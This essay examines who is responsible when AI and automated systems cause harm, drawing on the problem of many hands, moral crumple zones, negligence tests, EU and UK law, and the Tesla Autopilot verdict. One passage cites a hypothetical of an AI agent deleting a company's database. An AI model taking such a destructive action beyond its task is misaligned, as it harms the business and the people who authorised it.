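The first premise is too strict. A man who lets an aggressive dog loose near a school can't predict which child it will bite, but we blame him for taking the risk. The head-scan tool's vendor can't predict which bleeds the model will miss either, but tests show that it misses about one in ten. The vendor can answer for selling it with that error rate, and the hospital for deciding what happens to the scans it doesn't flag. Matthias's argument is stronger for a model that keeps learning after release, because the old test results may no longer describe it, although somebody still chose to let it keep learning.

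The gap is also mainly about blame, since a law can make a manufacturer pay for a defective product even if nobody was careless. Some patients will still die from errors that nobody could have foreseen, even though everybody took reasonable care. Nobody is to blame for those deaths, but the same was true of some accidents long before machine learning.

Medsker and Virmani (2026) raise a similar worry about AI agents in *The accountability vacuum*. No single person controls every step that leads to an agent's action, and the agent may act faster than anyone can intervene. But they also object to explaining a failure by calling the system "autonomous", because this draws attention away from human decisions. If an agent deletes a company's database, somebody trained it, somebody gave it permission to delete things and somebody approved its use. This seems right, but it suggests that too many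 people might often be responsible, rather than none.

### Many hands, and the nearest pair

The political theorist Dennis Thompson called this the problem of many hands in 1980. He was writing about governments, where so many officials contribute to a decision that it is hard to say who is morally responsible for the result. The forgotten scanner is a small example. A manager bought it, an engineer installed it, a technician marked the job as finished and the vendor's trainer never asked how many scanners the hospital had. Any of them could have prevented the death, and each can blame the others. Thompson thought we should judge people by what they personally contributed and knew, rather than blaming whoever is at the top or blaming the whole organisation equally.

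In practice, blame often falls on whoever was closest to the machine. The anthropologist Madeleine Elish calls such a person a moral crumple zone if they had little power to prevent the failure. They protect the technology and the company behind it by absorbing the blame, much as a car's crumple zone protects the people inside by absorbing the force of a crash. As an earlier example, Kroll and colleagues recall that the American car industry blamed crashes on reckless drivers until Ralph Nader attacked that view in *Unsafe at Any Speed* (1965).

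The safety driver in Tempe is an obvious candidate, and she was the only person charged. Arizona prosecutors announced in March 2019 that they saw no basis for charging Uber with a crime. The following year, prosecutors charged the driver with negligent homicide. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to a lesser charge, endangerment, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

The driver fits Elish's description only partly. An attentive driver would have had time to react, and she was streaming a television show, so she deserves some of the blame. But she had only seconds to react, while the people at Uber who took away the second employee and switched off the Volvo's braking had months to think about those decisions. Her punishment looks unfair because nobody else received any.

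This can happen even when the prosecutors and everyone else involved are trying to be fair. To convict someone of a crime like this one, prosecutors have to prove beyond reasonable doubt that a particular person was extremely careless. A video of a driver looking at her phone makes that fairly easy. It is much harder when a dozen people reached a decision over several meetings, so criminal liability may tend to fall on the person closest to the accident.

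### Responsibility should follow power

A better principle is that whoever has the power to prevent harm should be responsible for preventing it. That power requires information about the danger, time to act, the skill to choose the right action and the authority to take it. Someone who lacks any of these can't prevent the harm, however conscientious they are.

Lawyers have a related test. In 1947 the American judge Learned Hand proposed that people are negligent if they skip a precaution whose burden, B, is smaller than the probability of harm, P, times the size of the loss, L:

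B < P × L

In 1970 the legal scholar Guido Calabresi added the idea that accident costs should generally fall on whoever could avoid them most cheaply. The table applies both ideas to the forgotten scanner, using illustrative costs.

| | Information | Time | Skill and authority | Yearly cost of a precaution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologist | Sees scans without flags, but not the reason | Minutes, between scans | Can read the scans, but can't change the forwarding rule | £6,000 to count each scanner's flags by hand |
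| Hospital's IT lead | Knows that a new scanner is coming | Weeks | Can change the forwarding rule | £200 to check the connection |
| Vendor | Knows that hospitals sometimes forget scanners | Months | Can change the software | £500, as this hospital's share of building a counter |

Suppose forgotten scanners would cause an expected loss of £200,000 a year if nobody acted. By Hand's test, each of the three would be negligent not to act if the other two did nothing. But if the IT lead's check prevents 90% of the loss, £20,000 remains, and the vendor's counter is still well worth its £500 cost. If the counter prevents 90% of what remains, £2,000 is left, which doesn't justify spending £6,000 of the radiologist's time. So the duty belongs to the IT lead and the vendor.

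The answer differs for other failures at the same hospital. If the radiologist dismisses a flag on an obvious bleed on a quiet night, the failure is hers, because she had everything she needed. If she dismisses the same flag with nine scans waiting and nobody to answer the telephone, much of the responsibility belongs to the managers who set the rota. If the vendor knew that the model misses thin bleeds against the skull and left this out of the instructions, much of the responsibility for missing one belongs to the vendor. Under this principle, responsibility therefore depends on the particular failure, and a contract that makes one party responsible for "safety" in general is likely to assign some failures to the wrong party.

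### Does sharing responsibility weaken it?

Many managers would object that when several people are responsible, nobody feels responsible, and there is good evidence for this. In 1968 John Darley and Bibb Latané had students talk over an intercom, then played a recording of another participant apparently having a seizure. Of the students who thought nobody else could hear, 85% went for help before the seizure ended, compared with 62% of those who thought one other person was listening and 31% of those who thought four were.

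If real listeners had behaved like this and decided independently, the chance that at least one of them went for help would have been about 85% in every case, so four extra people would have added nothing. A hospital that tells five staff members to "keep an eye on" the model might likewise get no more protection than if it had told one.

But those students all had the same duty, and nobody had assigned it to any one of them. The hospital can give the IT lead, the radiologist and the managers different duties, so none of them can assume somebody else is doing theirs. It also needs one named person to check whether the others have done their part and to deal with problems that none of their duties cover. That person has to answer for whether the arrangement worked, but doesn't have to take all the blame for a death.

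The principle also has to count power that people could reasonably have obtained, as well as the power they had at the time. Otherwise, companies could escape responsibility by withholding power from their staff. A hospital could forbid radiologists to switch off the model, then say after a death that nobody on duty had the power to prevent it. But the managers could have granted that power, so the responsibility moves to them. Similarly, a vendor can't excuse itself by saying it didn't know about missed bleeds if it could have collected reports of them.

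A company that moves the power to a subsidiary with no money is harder to deal with. The principle would correctly place responsibility on the subsidiary, but the patient's family would get nothing unless the law required the subsidiary to have insurance or enough funds.

Companies may also do the opposite and give staff authority they can't use in practice. The hospital's protocol might allow the radiologist to stop the model at any time, while the rota leaves her unable to cope without it. The written right then does little except make her easier to blame. Anyone applying the principle has to check what people could really do, and the drills and seeded errors described earlier can help with this too.

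### What European law asks of vendors and hospitals

The European Union's AI Act divides responsibility for safety between the provider, who develops an AI system, and the deployer, who uses it. For systems classed as high-risk, Article 14 requires providers to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. Overseers must be able to understand its limits, remain aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. Article 26 requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the support they need.

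The provider supplies much of the information and the deployer supplies the skill and the authority, which comes close to the principle that responsibility follows power. But Article 26 doesn't mention time, so a hospital could assign a well-trained radiologist with full authority and give her only thirty seconds for each scan. Whether that breaks the law would depend on whether a court counts time as "support", which it probably should.

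These duties were due to apply from August 2026 to systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as hiring tools, and from August 2027 to AI in regulated products, such as medical devices. The National Law Review reported that an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, came into force in July 2026 and moved these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively. The head-scan tool would normally fall under the later date.

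The AI Act doesn't settle who compensates a patient. The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive to make it easier for victims to prove that someone's fault in using or supplying an AI system had harmed them, but it has withdrawn the proposal, as Medsker and Virmani point out. A revised Product Liability Directive treats software as a product and covers products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026.

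### Britain's line between drivers and passengers

Britain divides responsibility more sharply for cars. Under the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, the person in the driving seat of an authorised car is a "user-in-charge" while the car drives itself, and commits no offence if it drives badly. The company that put the car forward for authorisation has general responsibility for ensuring that it can still drive itself safely and legally. According to the Law Commission's *Legal reforms to allow safe introduction of automated vehicles announced*, this company would face regulatory sanctions if anything went wrong. The company must also be competent and in good financial standing, which makes it harder to avoid responsibility by using a subsidiary with no assets.

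The user's immunity covers only criminal law. Compulsory motor insurance compensates victims, and a 2018 Act extended it to automated driving, according to Simmons & Simmons' *Liability to Licensing*. The insurer can then try to recover the money from whoever caused the accident, so an injured cyclist doesn't have to find out whether a person or a program was at fault.

The immunity ends if the car signals the user to take over and the time allowed runs out. Ministers must therefore set requirements meant to ensure that anyone who could lawfully be in charge, including a disabled person, can perceive the signal and has enough time to respond. The car must also cope safely if nobody responds. If the user takes over and then crashes because of something the car did earlier, the legal test is what a careful and competent driver would have done in that situation. These rules follow the principle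 closely because they give people responsibility only along with the information and time they need to act on it.

But the immunity applies only to cars that don't need anyone to watch the road. ITPro's *Self-driving car users shouldn't be accountable for accidents, report suggests* reports that the Law Commissions considered it a flaw for a system to rely on "passive" human attention. The Act doesn't ban such systems, but it leaves their drivers responsible for the driving, even if the car does nearly all of it. A driver whose car narrowly fails to qualify for authorisation could be in much the same position as the safety driver in Tempe.

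Ministers have tried to make sure that drivers know when they still have to pay attention. From 7 January 2027, companies may use words such as "self-driving" and "driverless" to market a car only if it is officially authorised or listed as able to drive itself. According to the Department for Transport's *Protecting marketing terms for automated vehicles* (2026), the reason is that misleading marketing can make drivers think they don't have to pay attention. "Autopilot" isn't one of the protected words, but using it could still be an offence if it is likely to mislead people about what the car can do.

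A user who claims immunity has to prove that she was the user-in-charge at the time, and the proof will usually be in the car's records. Mondaq's *Consultation On The Wider Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) identifies access to these records as one of the main unsettled issues for insurers. If only the manufacturer can read the records, the user will have to rely on a company that may benefit from blaming her.

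The company behind the authorisation does not take over every duty either. Mondaq's *How Will The Transport Manager's Role Change When Fleets Become Automated?* gives the example of a lorry that returns to its depot with mud over a sensor and leaves again at five in the morning without anyone checking it. If the lorry then fails to detect another vehicle, investigators will ask why the operator let it out. The operator is in much the same position as the hospital with the forgotten scanner.

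Most of this is not yet in force. Simmons & Simmons' *Key Updates to the UK’s Self-Driving Regime* (2026) reports that rules on permits for automated taxis and buses took effect in May 2026 and applications for a pilot scheme opened the same month. No car can be authorised under the Act until Parliament approves a statement of safety principles. The government's consultation on a draft closed in September. The draft requires cars to be as safe as a careful and competent human driver, which techUK's *Automated Vehicle Safety standards proposed by the government* calls a much higher standard than that of the average driver. The government aims to implement the Act fully in the second half of 2027, according to Mondaq's *Self-driving Vehicles Take To The Road*.

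### A jury divides the fault

A US jury recently had to divide the fault for a crash in which the driver was supposed to be watching the road. In April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla in Key Largo, Florida, using its Autopilot driver-assistance system. He dropped his phone, bent down to look for it and went through a junction at about 62 mph. Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, were standing beside a parked SUV when his car hit it. The crash killed her and severely injured him.

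McGee admitted he was wrong to be distracted. Tesla blamed him alone, saying he had been pressing the accelerator, which overrode Autopilot's speed control. The victims' lawyers replied that Tesla let drivers use Autopilot on roads it was not designed for and did too little to make sure they paid attention. According to Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025), the verdict suggests that the jury accepted both arguments.

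In August 2025 the jury found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%. It valued the victims' losses at $129 million, which made Tesla's share about $42.6 million, and added $200 million to punish the company. McGee won't pay his share because he was not a defendant (Reuters, 2025). He had already settled with the victims. Tesla had turned down a $60 million settlement offer (Fortune, 2025).

The percentages divide the damages, so they must add up to 100%, unlike shares of preventable harm. They still show that the jury found the company partly at fault, even though the driver was obviously at fault too.

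The result depended on who the victims were. Marquette University Law School points out that most fatal Autopilot crashes have killed the driver. In most states, a driver who is 67% at fault can't recover damages, so McGee's family would have received nothing under the same split of fault if he had died instead. A company's liability can therefore be much smaller than its share of the fault.

The judge refused to overturn the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla appealed (Insurance Journal, 2026). The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia have asked the appeal court to reverse the verdict or at least reduce the punitive award to three times the compensation, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. Tesla was still asking the court to vacate the verdict in November (Curley, 2026, *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal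 Crash Verdict*).

### Does the prospect of paying make organisations safer?

Groups on both sides of the appeal have made claims about incentives that serve their own interests. Business groups argue that the verdict could stifle innovation (Kang, 2026, *Tesla's $243M Crash Verdict Can't Stand, Biz Groups Say*). An association of lawyers who represent victims says that such verdicts encourage safer products (Curley, 2026, *Plaintiffs Bar Says $243M Tesla Verdict Doesn't Hurt Innovation*).

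In theory, companies take too little care if they pay for only some of the harm they cause. In 1998 the economists Mitchell Polinsky and Steven Shavell argued that damages should be multiplied to make up for this. If a company pays in one case out of four, it should pay four times the harm in that case. Tesla's total bill is about 5.7 times its share of the compensation. On this theory, that would be right if about one such victim in six collects. The states' proposal would reduce the multiple to four. The jury wasn't doing this calculation, and nobody knows what proportion of such victims collect.

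The best evidence on whether liability improves safety comes from other fields, and it is mixed. In 2020 Michelle Mello and colleagues reviewed research on whether doctors and hospitals provide better care when they face a greater risk of lawsuits. Of 20 studies of deaths outside obstetrics, 15 found no link. A 2019 study by Michael Frakes and Jonathan Gruber compared patients in American military hospitals, where soldiers on active duty can't sue over their treatment but other patients can. The hospitals spent about 5% less on inpatient care for the patients who couldn't sue, with no measurable harm to them. So liability changed what doctors did, but apparently without making patients safer.

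Liability seems to improve safety more in workplaces than in medicine. Michael Moore and Kip Viscusi estimated in 1989 that deaths at work in the United States would be more than a fifth higher without workers' compensation, under which employers pay for injuries whether or not they were careless. One possible reason is that a large employer's premiums depend on its own accident record, while a doctor's malpractice premiums usually don't depend much on hers. An employer can also change the machines, training and staffing, which one doctor can't. If this is right, liability works best when it falls on an organisation with the power to reduce the risk, but the studies weren't designed to test that.

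Liability could distort radiologists' judgement. In 2025 Michael Bernstein and colleagues gave mock jurors a case in which a radiologist had missed a brain bleed. About 73% sided with the patient if an AI tool had flagged the bleed, compared with 50% if the tool had missed it too. A radiologist who knows this has a reason to accept every flag, including the false ones, and perhaps to worry less about scans the tool hasn't flagged. The effect largely disappeared when jurors learned how often the tool's flags were false, so a hospital that records false flags may help its staff use their own judgement.

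Nobody seems to have done a comparable study of companies that develop AI. Even if Tesla improves its driver monitoring now, it will be hard to attribute the change to the verdict, because the company had already recalled about two million cars in December 2023 to add warnings, after an investigation by the American road safety regulator. The delay is also a problem, because the verdict came more than six years after the crash in Key Largo, long enough for many of the people who designed the system to have changed jobs.

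Insurers can react sooner, because they see many claims at once. In the 1980s American anaesthetists began studying malpractice claims from insurers' files and found that breathing problems caused the largest group of serious injuries. Reviewers thought better monitoring would have prevented many of them. The profession adopted monitoring standards, and some insurers charged anaesthetists less if they used the new monitoring equipment. Anaesthesia became much safer, though better drugs and training also contributed.

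Fear of lawsuits can also keep such information hidden. In 2001 the University of Michigan's hospitals began telling patients about medical errors and offering compensation without waiting to be sued. New claims fell from about 7.0 to 4.5 per 100,000 patient visits. This suggests that a hospital can admit its mistakes without facing many more lawsuits, although claims were also falling elsewhere in Michigan. The drop doesn't show that fewer patients were harmed.
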